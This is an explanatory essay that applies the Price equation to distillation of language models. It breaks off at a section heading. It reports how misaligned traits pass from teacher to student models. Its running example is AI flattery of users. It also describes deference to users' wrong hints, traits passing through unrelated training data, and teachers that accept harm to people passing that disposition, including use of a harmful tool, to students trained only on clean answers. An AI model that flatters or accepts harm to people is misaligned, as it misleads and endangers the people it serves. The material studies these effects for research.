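# The Price equation and learning biases in AI distillation

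## How language models learn from other models

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller, and the usual aim is to give a model that is cheaper to run some of the abilities of an expensive one. But the student can also pick up the teacher's habits, such as how long it reasons before answering or how readily it flatters users. Theorists of cultural evolution have studied this kind of inheritance among people for decades. One of their tools is the Price equation, which splits the change in an average trait into a part due to whom learners copy and a part due to how they alter what they copy.

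A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on its largest model, describes pretraining on 20 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour, typically questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes several attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

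Teachers can enter at any of these stages, and they do so in three main ways.

### Three ways to copy a teacher

The simplest method is to train the student model on text that the teacher model writes. Engineers send the teacher a large set of prompts, collect its answers, and train the student to predict them token by token. Training data written by a model is called synthetic data. This method requires only the teacher's answers, so it works even when the teacher belongs to another company and its inner workings are secret. The student learns from a sample of the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher flatters in 30 of every 100 answers, roughly 30 of every 100 training examples will also flatter, unless somebody filters them first. A student that fits this unfiltered data well will end up flattering at about the same rate.

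A written answer shows only the token the teacher picked, and nothing of the alternatives it nearly picked. The second method recovers them. At every position in a text a language model assigns a probability to each token it might write next, and engineers can train the student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Take an invented case in which the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "probably" 0.3 and "no" 0.1, while the student gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of

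p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student),

which here comes to about 0.16 and falls to zero when the two sets agree. Training pushes it down. In classical distillation, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sets out, the student learns from these soft targets and from the ordinary correct answers together.

The direction of the comparison affects what the student copies. The formula above penalizes a student for neglecting anything the teacher does often. Swapping the two models' roles in the formula instead penalizes the student for doing things the teacher would rarely do. According to the short history in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), some later methods made that swap, and their students concentrate on the teacher's main patterns that they can represent. These students are presumably more likely to lose the teacher's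 rare habits.

Both methods have a weakness when the teacher supplies the text. During training the student only ever continues passages that the teacher began. In use it continues its own, mistakes included, and one odd choice can lead it into territory it never saw in training. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this a train-test mismatch, and on-policy distillation, the third method, removes it by having the student write the text. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model's way of choosing what to do next.)

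It goes like this. The student receives a prompt and writes a full response. Both models then go over that response, and at each position each one reports the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. The token's score is the difference of the logarithms:

score = log p_teacher − log p_student.

Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive, meaning that the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if its score is negative. With the invented numbers above, if the student wrote "probably", the score is log(0.3/0.1), or about +1.10. "Yes" would score log(0.6/0.8), or about −0.29, and "no" would score zero because both models give it the same probability. The teacher scores the student's text without writing any of its own. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this version, which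 scores only the chosen token, as the most common in earlier work. Another version compares the two models on a short list of the tokens to which the student gave the highest probabilities.

Who writes the text and what the teacher supplies are separate choices. The experiments in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) vary only which model writes the text, and both arms compare the same two sets of probabilities. When the student writes, a teacher that only scores can strengthen or weaken what the student already sometimes does, but it can't score a behaviour the student never tries. Teacher-written text can include such behaviours.

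### Behaviour is copied, weights sometimes shared

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine its output. All three methods adjust the student's own weights in small steps towards values that produce similar behaviour, without copying any of the teacher's weights. The student's values may be very different from the teacher's. Because no weights are copied, a student can learn from a teacher of a different size or design. Human learning is comparable in this respect, since a pupil picks up an accent by hearing it.

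Some students share weights with their teachers because both descend from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model), not because the teacher's weights were copied into the student. For example, engineers may train a copy of a checkpoint into a specialist, then use the specialist to teach the original. *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes pairs with and without this kind of relationship. In one pair, the teacher is the student after further reinforcement learning. In another, a teacher with about 30 billion parameters (another word for weights) teaches a student with 1.7 billion from the same product family, and neither descends from the other. The distinction matters because a common starting point appears to let traits pass through training data that has no visible connection with them, as in the lineages in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

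Two models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same data. NVIDIA adapted the pretraining mixture for Ultra from the mixtures it had used for two smaller models in the same series. Some similarity among the three would be unsurprising even if none had been trained on another's outputs. Attributing a student's behavior to its teacher therefore requires ruling out shared training data as the cause.

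### A pipeline from 2026

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) documents a production pipeline that uses all three methods on one model. To make Super, which has 120 billion parameters, NVIDIA trained the previous Super's base model on 1 trillion tokens to match the probabilities of Ultra, a larger base model with 550 billion parameters. To save storage, the recipe keeps only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and combines the rest into one extra slot. The smaller Lightning model, whose teacher was the old Super, was still trained on the classical mixture of objectives, with a weight of 0.9 on matching the teacher and 0.1 on predicting the actual next token.

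NVIDIA then trained Super on text written by teacher models, much of it from other companies' models. Kimi K3 supplied worked answers in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote mathematical proofs, and GLM-5.2 solved programming-contest problems. An earlier Kimi model produced demonstrations for questions about video, of which NVIDIA kept 14,169, containing 81,366 actions. NVIDIA found that Ultra's performance levelled off after one pass through the answers from its main reasoning teacher, while Super's kept rising over several passes through Kimi K3's answers. NVIDIA guesses that a smaller student takes longer to absorb Kimi's denser reasoning. That may be right, but the comparison can't separate the teacher's effect from the student's because both changed.

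To fine-tune Ultra, NVIDIA collected 3.7 million mathematics samples with answers from two DeepSeek models, 3.5 million programming traces from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and about 370,000 conversations in which a DeepSeek model operated a computer terminal.

On-policy distillation came last. After 120 steps of reinforcement learning, NVIDIA branched specialist teachers off Super, in areas such as reasoning, software tool use and agreeable conversation. The teachers then scored the writing of the checkpoint they had branched from, so they shared weights with their student by descent. The first stage ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts and the second for 40 steps of 1,024, or about 56,000 prompts in total. That is tiny beside a trillion tokens, yet the model's behaviour changed a good deal. On a test of banking tasks, it had fallen into runaway loops in 153 of 776 attempts, repeatedly reopening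 settled conclusions. Afterwards it did so once. Average output fell from 35,173 tokens per attempt to 13,669. These figures compare the model before and after the whole procedure, so the effect of each teacher can't be separated.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also trains a separate expert for each domain and merges the experts into one model by on-policy distillation. For Ultra, NVIDIA ran this cycle twice and branched some of the second round's teachers from the first round's student. Ultra's pretraining data included 5.4 million legal case summaries written by Alibaba's Qwen3 model, and Ultra's base model was later a teacher for Super's. Qwen3, Ultra and Super therefore amount to a short lineage, a chain of models in which each learns from the outputs of the one before. Any quirk of Qwen3's prose that survived both steps would now be in Super as well.

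### Cultural evolution, and its application to machines

Cultural evolution is the study of how learned traits, such as skills, beliefs and turns of phrase, change in a population as its members learn from one another. Researchers gave the field its mathematical form in the 1980s by adapting models from population genetics to cases where a child might learn from parents, teachers, friends or strangers. Its central observation is that people seldom copy at random. Departures from random copying are called learning biases, a term that doesn't imply error. The three best known are content bias, a tendency to adopt some variants because of their own characteristics; prestige bias, a tendency to copy people whom others defer to; and conformist bias, a tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than its share of the population would predict.

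The fullest early attempt to include machines in this picture was *Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues. They define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social transmission. This definition does not require the individuals to be human. Evolution of any kind needs variation, transmission and selection, and they examine the role of machines in each. Their best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Only part of the gain came from imitating the program, since people also began to play moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had used. Their example of transmission is chatbots, and their example of selection is recommender systems, which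 influence what people see and whom they learn from.

Nearly all of this concerns people learning from machines, or machines from people. Brinkmann and colleagues describe even reinforcement learning from human ratings as a classroom, where the machine is a student who offers solutions and the human is a teacher who chooses among them. They mention machines learning from machine-made content in only one line of a table of "tentative conjectures", where they suggest that selection among such content might become the main driver of cultural evolution. Three years later, machines routinely learn from machine-made content, with models like Kimi K3 as teachers and models like Super as students.

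Other researchers have since studied how models learn from other models, mostly to explain model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when successive generations of models train on text written by earlier ones. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) derives predictions from theories of how human languages change as people pass them on, and tests them over ten generations. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) uses population genetics instead and treats training on a model's output as inheritance.

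The Price equation has seldom been applied to distillation. Biologists and anthropologists have used it to study cultural transmission among people, and Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, used it to put many learning algorithms into one mathematical form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) came closest to applying it to distillation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, which tracked how a small model's deference to users' wrong hints changed during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Averaged over repeated runs, their estimate from the equation came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. However, their population consists of the possible outputs of a single model, with no teacher.

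No published study appears to have divided the change in a trait across a population of teachers and students into the equation's two parts. Applying the equation to distillation therefore means combining a theory built for people with model experiments that were usually designed to measure something else.

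## The Price equation for learned behaviour

George Price published his equation in 1970 as a contribution to evolutionary genetics, though he thought the idea applied far more widely. One of his illustrations was a shopper choosing apples, which Mann (2025) works through with numbers in *The Price Equation Since Price*. A grocer has three apples with quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. The shopper buys only the best, so the average in the basket is 0.9, and the whole rise of 0.4 comes from the choice. If the shopper instead squeezes every apple before deciding, and each loses 0.05 in quality, the basket's average is 0.85. The rise of 0.35 is then the sum of +0.4 from choosing and −0.05 from handling.

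The Price equation applies to distillation as it does to the grocer's example, with teacher models in place of the apples and their students in place of the basket. Some teachers supply more students than others, which corresponds to choosing the apples. Students also differ from their teachers, which corresponds to the changes caused by handling. This second part may be much larger for students than for apples, because each student is a new model rather than a slightly altered version of its teacher.

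### Deriving the equation

Let z be a teacher's trait, for example the fraction of its answers that flatter the user, and let p be that teacher's share of the teacher population. If three teachers count equally, each has p = 1/3. The mean of z across teachers is Σ pz, where Σ means the sum over all teachers.

Next, we group the students by teacher. Let p′ be the share of all students that learned from a given teacher, and z′ the average trait of those students. The mean trait of all students is then Σ p′z′. A student belongs to the group of the teacher it learned from, even if it is more like another teacher. For example, if a student of a teacher that flatters at 0.2 flatters at 0.4, it stays in the 0.2 teacher's group, even if another teacher also flatters at 0.4.

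The change in the mean is the difference between the two sums:

change in mean = Σ p′z′ − Σ pz.

The only trick in the derivation is to subtract and add Σ p′z, which is the mean the students would have had if each had copied its teacher perfectly:

change in mean = (Σ p′z − Σ pz) + (Σ p′z′ − Σ p′z).

Only the shares change in the first bracket, and only the traits change in the second, with the shares held at their new values. Frank (2026) points out in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that this is the product rule of calculus adapted to finite steps.

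The rest is relabelling. Define a teacher's cultural fitness as c = p′/p. A teacher with c = 1.5 has one and a half times the students it would have had under an even division, and the average of c across the teachers is always 1. Write Δz for z′ − z, the gap between a teacher and its students. Substituting these into the brackets gives the Price equation:

change in mean = cov(c, z) + E(cΔz).

Here E is the average over teachers, and cov is the covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if teachers with more of the trait also have more students, and negative if they have fewer. The transmission term, E(cΔz), averages the gaps between students and teachers, with each teacher's gap weighted by c.

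The selection term is a covariance, so it equals the slope of cultural fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait among teachers. If the slope stays the same but the teachers' trait values are half as far apart, the selection term is a quarter as large. If all the available teachers flatter at nearly the same rate, choosing carefully among them can hardly change the next generation's average rate of flattery.

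### Learners with several teachers

A child has two genetic parents who contribute about equally, but a person may learn from many others and take more from some than from others. El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, adapted the equation to this kind of cultural learning. To account for unequal influence, we can divide each learner into fractions that add up to 1. A student model that owes three quarters of its behaviour to one teacher and a quarter to another counts as 0.75 of a student for the first and 0.25 for the second. Each teacher's z′ becomes an average over its students, weighted by those fractions, and the derivation still holds without changes.

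NVIDIA's Super would be divided among its many teachers in this way. Researchers dispute how to measure such fractions, and whether influence among people has a definite measure at all. The Price equation takes the fractions as given. It also needs the trait of every teacher and every student. Nettle (2020) stresses in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that influence must run only from the earlier generation to the later.

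### Constitutive and induced bias

Cultural fitness appears in both terms of the equation, so the transmission term still depends partly on whom the students copied. Because c averages 1, it splits again:

E(cΔz) = E(Δz) + cov(c, Δz).

The first piece, E(Δz), is the constitutive bias, the average gap between students and teachers when every teacher counts once, however many students it has. Suppose all the students start from the same base model, which raises each student's rate of flattery 0.05 above its teacher's. The constitutive bias is then 0.05 and the second piece is zero.

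That second piece, cov(c, Δz), is the induced bias. It appears when students of much-copied teachers drift from their teachers by a different amount, or in a different direction, than students of little-copied teachers do. Suppose the most popular teachers write long, careful answers that small students can't reproduce, while obscure teachers write short answers that any student can match. Answers will then shorten most among the students of popular teachers, and the induced bias for length will be negative. Despite its name, the induced bias measures only an association between popularity and drift, and popularity itself need not alter what students learn.

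### Three teachers, worked through

An invented example shows all the terms at once. In it, three teachers count equally, each student has one teacher, and all students of the same teacher turn out alike.

| Teacher | Flattery rate (z) | Share of students (p′) | Cultural fitness (c) | Students' rate (z′) | Gap (Δz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.40 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.05 |
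| C | 0.60 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The teachers' mean is 0.40. If every student had copied its teacher exactly, the students' mean would have been 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.34. The selection term is therefore 0.34 − 0.40 = −0.06. It is negative because the teachers that flatter less have more students.

The transmission term is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = +0.065. Counting each teacher once, the gaps average 0.05, which is the constitutive bias. The remaining 0.015 is induced bias, and arises because the most-copied teacher also has the students that drift furthest upwards. Adding up,

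−0.06 + 0.05 + 0.015 = +0.005.

The students' average flattery is 0.405. Flattery has risen slightly, even though half of the students learned from the least flattering teacher and only a fifth from the most flattering.

The mean rose only from 0.400 to 0.405 because two changes, each more than ten times as large as the net result, almost cancelled. Mann notes that the equation also works on a trait's squared distance from the mean, so it can also track changes in variety. Among the three teachers, that squared distance averages 0.0267. Selection alone would have raised it slightly, to 0.0280. Transmission then lowered it to about 0.0138, roughly half the teachers' value, because the students of A and B ended up much closer to the students of C than their teachers had been to C.

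### How much difference did selection make?

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that −0.06 is not clearly the effect of selection. They measure a cause's effect by asking what would have happened without it, everything else staying the same. In the example, removing selection means giving each teacher a third of the students. The students would then have averaged 0.45, a rise of 0.05. The actual rise was 0.005, so by this test selection lowered the students' average by 0.045.

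If we instead remove biased transmission, so that every student copies perfectly, the mean falls by 0.06. Transmission therefore made a difference of +0.065. Adding this to the −0.045 for selection gives +0.02, which is four times the actual change. The sum is too large because the induced bias of 0.015, which arises only when both causes operate, is counted in both differences. The two differences would add up to the actual change only if there were no induced bias, so there is no single answer to how much of the change was due to selection.

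Selection contributed −0.045 here rather than −0.06 because students inherited only part of the differences between their teachers. If one teacher is 0.2 above another, its students are only 0.15 above the other's students. The ratio of these differences, 0.75, measures how closely students resemble their teachers, and multiplying −0.06 by 0.75 gives −0.045.

This reasoning depends on an assumption that isn't part of the equation: changing how many students a teacher has would not change how each student behaves. The assumption is plausible when every student gets the same amount of training text and only the number of students varies. It's much less plausible when several teachers contribute to one student, because doubling one teacher's share of the training text would probably also change how well the student learned from that share.

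A model that trains no students also poses a problem, because it has no Δz. The two-term equation is unaffected, since c = 0 removes the missing value, but the split into constitutive and induced bias depends on it. If a fourth teacher that flatters at 0.8 and has no students is added to the invented example, the selection term becomes −0.16 and the transmission term stays at +0.065. Price's convention sets the missing Δz to zero, which makes the constitutive bias 0.0375. Using the average Δz of the other teachers leaves the constitutive bias at 0.05. If the trend among the first three teachers continued, a student of the fourth would have flattered 0.05 less than its teacher, and the constitutive bias would be 0.025.

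For causal questions, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the last of these conventions, which fills in the difference between parent and offspring that would have appeared if the missing offspring had existed. This is far more practical for distillation than for animals, because engineers can train a student on the unused model and measure it, while biologists can't observe offspring that were never born.

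### Three causes of one trend

Nettle's simulations extend the problem from one generation to twenty. The trait is the entropy of a song, meaning how hard it is to predict the next note. Low-entropy songs use few pitches and note lengths and repeat whole phrases, so they are easy to learn. Each simulated population has 1,000 singers, and in each new generation every singer learns from five singers in the generation before. Nettle ran three versions:

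- Singers of simple songs attract more learners, and learners on average reproduce what they hear. The selection term is negative and the transmission term is close to zero.
- Learners pick their teachers at random but forget details and fill the holes with something more predictable. Selection is close to zero and transmission is negative.
- Singers of complex songs have the prestige and attract more learners, who can't quite reproduce the difficult passages. Selection is positive in every generation, and a larger negative transmission term outweighs it.

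The three curves of average entropy look almost identical. Songs become steadily simpler in each version, including the last, where singers of complex songs always have more followers.

In genetics, a steady trend is usually due to selection, because DNA copying doesn't depend on what the copied sequence does and the transmission term is therefore generally near zero. Nettle argues that assuming the same about culture misleads the people who study it, because human learners have imperfect memories, expectations and purposes of their own, and change what they copy in consistent directions. Student models seem to fall somewhere in between. Their training penalizes any departure from the teacher's text, whatever the text contains, but they start from base models that already favour some ways of writing, and a small student may be unable to reproduce everything in the data.

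Suppose flattery falls steadily over several generations of distilled models. The developers may have chosen less flattering teachers. They may have ignored flattery when choosing teachers, while the students' base models reduced it. Or they may have preferred more flattering teachers, perhaps because users rate those models highly, while a later stage of training removed more flattery than the choice of teachers added. Average flattery can follow the same curve in all three cases, so the trend alone isn't enough to identify the cause. But the cause affects what developers should do. In the third case, a developer who attributed the improvement to the choice of teachers and dropped the later stage would see flattery start to rise.

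To tell the explanations apart, researchers need either to know who taught whom or to run experiments that rule out one cause. Nettle describes such experiments on people. MacCallum and colleagues had the public choose among computer-generated tunes, which allowed selection but no error in copying. Ravignani and Delgado allowed biased copying but no selection. In both cases the material changed steadily towards features found in real music. Eriksson and Coultas measured the two causes separately, by recording which stories people chose to read and how they altered the ones they retold. Both the choices and the alterations favoured disgusting content.

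In the most common design, one person learns a story or a made-up language and reproduces it for the next, who does the same. Everyone in such a chain has exactly one learner, so c is always 1 and the selection term is zero. Even so, stories soon become unrecognizable, and languages develop regular grammar within a few steps. Nettle takes this as a sign that transmission shapes much of human culture, perhaps more than selection does. The chains show that transmission can produce such changes without selection, but not how often it does so outside the laboratory, because their design excludes selection.

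The same limit applies to experiments in which each model trains exactly one successor, so any trend in the models' average behaviour must come from transmission. But if the experimenters discard some of each model's outputs before training the next model, selection can act on individual outputs rather than on models.

### What the equation can't do

The Price equation is an identity, true of any two generations by the definition of an average. It describes a change but does not forecast the next one. Its right-hand side can be calculated only after the students have been trained and measured, and by then the change in the mean is already known. The values also don't carry over to the next generation, where developers may choose teachers differently and students may start from a new base model. Some critics therefore call the equation trivial. Gardner (2020) replies in *Price's equation made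 clear* that it is mainly useful as a general theory of selection, not as a predictor. A forecast needs an extra assumption about what will stay the same, for example that next year's students will drift from their teachers by as much as this year's did. That assumption may be false, and only evidence from outside the equation can support it.

Explaining a selection term also requires outside evidence. In the flattery example, the term could be negative because developers chose teachers for their candour, or because flattering models cost more to run and developers chose on price. Okasha and Otsuka use the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a trait, which occurs whenever the trait is correlated with fitness, and selection *for* it, which occurs only when the trait causes the fitness. Trait hitchhiking, which Soubki and colleagues studied in a single model, is selection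 of a behaviour without selection for it.

Glymour (2026) doubts that Okasha and Otsuka's approach can settle such questions. Glymour argues that hidden common causes may make the effects in the equation impossible to estimate, that Okasha and Otsuka set this problem aside for simplicity, and that their comparisons with imagined populations are not well justified. Glymour would instead work with partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side. The objection is serious for models already in use, since a company's budget or reputation could influence both how its model behaves and how many developers learn from it. It is less serious in an experiment, because a researcher can create a real population without selection by giving each teacher the same number of students, and then measure it.

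### Frank's use of the equation for learning algorithms

A different line of work applies the Price equation to machine learning itself. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank replaces the trait z with θ, a list of a model's parameters, and cultural fitness with relative performance, w. The selection term becomes the slope of performance against the parameters, which Frank calls the force, multiplied by a matrix of their variances and covariances, called the metric. The remaining term is the bias. With some random noise ξ added, the average parameters change by

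Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where M is the metric, f the force and b the bias. The bias splits exactly as the transmission term did above, into an average change, E(Δθ), and a covariance between performance and change. In many training algorithms the bias includes momentum, which adds a part of the previous steps to the current one.

Frank's version of the Price equation tracks parameters, unlike the cultural version. Frank starts with a population of alternative parameter lists, each with its own frequency, and then narrows it to a single list, which is the usual case when engineers train a language model. In both cases parameters pass directly from one step to the next, but this doesn't happen in distillation. When a student and its teacher differ in size, one list can't be subtracted from the other, so Δθ is undefined. Their rates of flattery can still be compared, which is why the cultural version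 tracks a behaviour.

Frank considers learning on two levels, where individuals learn and then pass something on. They may pass on only the parameters they started with, as animals pass on genes and not skills, or they may pass on the parameters as improved by learning. For example, in a deep Q-network, a system that learns to choose actions, the learned parameters periodically overwrite those of a second network. Frank compares this to cultural inheritance, although here the parameters themselves are copied, which doesn't happen in distillation.

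The two uses of the equation are nested. Training a student involves thousands of small updates to its parameters, and Frank's version can describe each one. The cultural version treats the whole training run as one step from the teacher's z to the student's z′, so Δz is the run's net effect on the behaviour.

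## What it means for one teacher to have more influence than another

When every student has one teacher, a teacher's cultural fitness, the c in the Price equation, is a count of its students. When students have several teachers, it depends on weights, the fractions of each student credited to each teacher. If all teachers count equally, a teacher's cultural fitness is the sum of its weights over all students, divided by the average such sum. Suppose two teachers share four students, and teacher A's weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. These add up to 2.25, which leaves 1.75 for teacher B. The average is 2, so A's cultural fitness is 1.125 and B's is 0.875.

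This arithmetic doesn't determine the weights, and different weights can lead to very different explanations of the same models. In another invented case, two teachers flatter at rates of 0.2 and 0.6, an average of 0.4, and their only student flatters at 0.5. With weights of one half each, the selection term is zero and the transmission term is +0.1, so the student seems to have drifted upwards from what it was taught. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the selection term is +0.1 and the transmission term is zero, so the student seems to have faithfully copied a mixture weighted towards the more flattering teacher. An analyst who chooses weights to make the teachers' weighted average match the student's rate will get a transmission term of zero whenever such weights exist.

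El Mouden and colleagues define cultural fitness by influence, which covers both how many people learn from someone and "the degree to which their traits are influenced".

### Lewens's objection

Lewens (2024) argues in *Cultural Selection* that this definition undermines the distinction on which the equation depends. Lewens starts from Price's idea that selection is about how much each member of an earlier set contributes to a later one, whether or not the contributions resemble their source. One of Price's examples was the composer Musorgsky, who visited an exhibition of 400 works by a dead friend and turned eleven of them into music. We could score each picture by the number of bars it inspired and ask whether Musorgsky favoured pictures that hung near the door. Music has no position in a room, so it makes no sense to ask whether it resembles the pictures in that trait, but we can still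 measure the selection.

Biologists can usually count an animal's offspring without checking whom they resemble. They can establish that an animal has four offspring and then discover that all four look like its neighbour. Lewens's next premise is that this separation is often impossible in culture, because we can't decide who somebody's cultural offspring are without looking at whom they resemble. If that is right, a measure of fitness based on influence already includes some of what the transmission term should measure.

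Lewens illustrates the difficulty with two inventors. Shy Simon builds an excellent gadget that nobody notices. Outgoing Oswald builds a poor one that everybody looks at. Many of them think they can do better, and they all end up with Simon's design because it is useful, cheap and easy to hit upon. They can't be Simon's cultural offspring, since his gadget had no effect on them. If we count them as Oswald's, and score Simon's design 1 and Oswald's 0, the inventors average 0.5, the selection term is −0.5 and the transmission term is +1. The total of +0.5 is correct, but the selection term is negative, as if people had favoured Oswald's design, when nobody wanted it. We could instead give Oswald a low fitness because no later gadget resembles his, but then we would be using resemblance to decide who counts as a parent.

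In preference training, engineers show a student model pairs of answers and train it towards one and away from the other. A model that wrote only the rejected answers supplies about half the text, but the student becomes less like that model.

Lewens's example of the bakers raises a different problem. It is clear who followed whom, but not how much the mentors influenced their disciples. Popular bakers with many disciples invent a technique for light cakes, and obscure bakers with few disciples invent one for heavy cakes. Every disciple ends up using the mentor's technique, and the average cake gets lighter. The transmission term is zero, so the whole improvement counts as selection. The disciples may have copied their mentors' videos movement by movement. Or they may have taken only loose inspiration, and gifted disciples, who tend to admire gifted bakers, worked out the good technique for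 themselves, while the less gifted worked out the bad one. The mentors had much less effect in the second case, but both terms have the same values in either case. Lewens calls the second case a false positive for selection.

In the baker example, talent affected both whom the disciples followed and what they baked, so the selection term can be large even when copying had little effect. Fitness is still defined, because we can count the disciples.

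### Copied from the teacher, or found anyway

A student model that gives its teacher's answer may have copied it, or it may have been about to give that answer anyway. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases sentence by sentence. They collected answers from three distilled reasoning models and calculated how probable each sentence was for the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. If a sentence was much more probable for the teacher than for the original student, they attributed it to the teacher. If those two probabilities were similar but the distilled student's was different, usually higher, they called the sentence boosted. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average, and teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer.

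A sentence may be boosted because of this particular teacher, or worked answers from any competent teacher might have boosted it too. To separate the two, engineers can train a control student, which is another copy of the same starting model given the same questions, but with answers from a teacher that is neutral on the trait of interest. Suppose a model flatters at 0.30, and at 0.50 after learning from a teacher that flatters at 0.60. The model has moved two thirds of the way towards its teacher, but if the control student flatters at 0.45, only 0.05 of the 0.20 rise is due to having the flattering teacher rather than the neutral one.

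Tang and Yen (2026) used such controls in *Imprinting*. They made two teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people when pursuing a goal and one that tended to avoid it, and kept the unmodified model as the neutral teacher. All three answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, and the training data contained only correct answers and no harmful requests or refusals. They then tested the students on workplace dilemmas. A small student, Qwen2.5-7B, avoided the harmful option in 31% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 46% after the neutral one and 59% after the harm-avoiding one.

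Another of their tests shows why a student's own earlier behaviour is a poor control. Qwen2.5-7B used an openly harmful software tool in 62% of scenarios before distillation, in 11.4% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, and in 0.8% after learning from the neutral teacher. Distillation on questions and answers made all the students much less likely to use any tool, so the harm-accepting teacher's effect, which was to increase harmful tool use, is visible only in comparison with the neutral teacher.

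In the baking example, the equivalent would be to assign talented students to teachers at random, including some with no technique to pass on, and count how many students make the light cake anyway.

### Three measures of a teacher's contribution

The simplest measure of a teacher's contribution to a student is its share of the training tokens, which developers can count before training starts. But that share can be a poor predictor of the teacher's effect. Tang and Yen found that the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens at about 2% of the positions in the text. Excluding those positions from training shrank the difference between the two teachers' students by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and by 59% for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens didn't produce a comparable reduction.

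They also trained students on mixtures of answers from the harm-accepting and neutral teachers. The table shows how often each student avoided harm. The percentages in brackets, calculated for this report from those rates, show how far each student had moved from the result of training only on harm-accepting answers towards the result of training only on neutral ones.

| Neutral teacher's share of answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
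|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.310 (0%) | 0.281 (0%) |
| 25% | 0.393 (57%) | 0.353 (43%) |
| 50% | 0.474 (113%) | 0.382 (61%) |
| 75% | 0.492 (125%) | 0.465 (111%) |
| 100% | 0.456 (100%) | 0.447 (100%) |

The values above 100% may be due to chance, since none of those students differed significantly from the all-neutral one. The 25% row is more informative because it shows that a quarter of the answers moved both students roughly halfway.

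Influence functions try to measure the effect itself. They estimate how a model's output would change if engineers retrained it without a particular training example. For an example d and an output q,

influence = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d).

Here g(d) is the gradient for the example, meaning how its training error changes with each of the model's weights, and g(q) is the same for the output. H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, and the superscript T turns g(q) from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. A large positive score means that training on d should have made q more likely. The sum of the scores of all a teacher's examples is an estimate of its contribution. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead averages the scores of up to five documents from each source. This average rates a source's typical document, so a teacher's contribution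 would also depend on how many documents it wrote.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which rarely happens with language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) tested the scores on small models trained with and without the sentences containing a given fact or grammatical construction. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or construction itself.

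Repetition makes the estimates worse. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. A standard method found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but it found less than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in fifty. A more robust method's recovery rate fell from 70% to 45%. This is worrying for distillation, where a teacher may repeat a habit in thousands of answers. Yu and colleagues found that the evidence was concentrated in a few tokens and was diluted by averaging over whole documents. Scoring only the strongest tokens, with a different error function, recovered 35 to 72 percentage points more of the right documents.

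The most direct way to measure a teacher's influence is to retrain the student without that teacher. This takes a lot of compute, partly because two training runs on identical data can give different models. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs, 51 for each of 50 random seeds, to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from one small model's training data. Removing whole teachers takes fewer runs, since five teachers would need six runs per seed, or 300 for 50 seeds. Developers also have to decide whether to replace the missing teacher's text. If they don't, the student trains on less text. If they substitute a neutral teacher's answers to the same questions, they have a control student.

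Even when retraining measures each teacher's effect perfectly, the separate effects may not sum to the combined effect. Suppose two teachers have the same flattering habit, and a student flatters at a rate of 0.55 after learning from either or both, but at 0.30 after learning from neither. Removing either teacher alone changes nothing, although together they raised the rate by 0.25. Averaging each teacher's effect over both orders in which they could be added gives each 0.125, and these effects do sum to 0.25. With five teachers, however, this method requires training on all 32 combinations.

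### Counting tokens as a reply to Lewens

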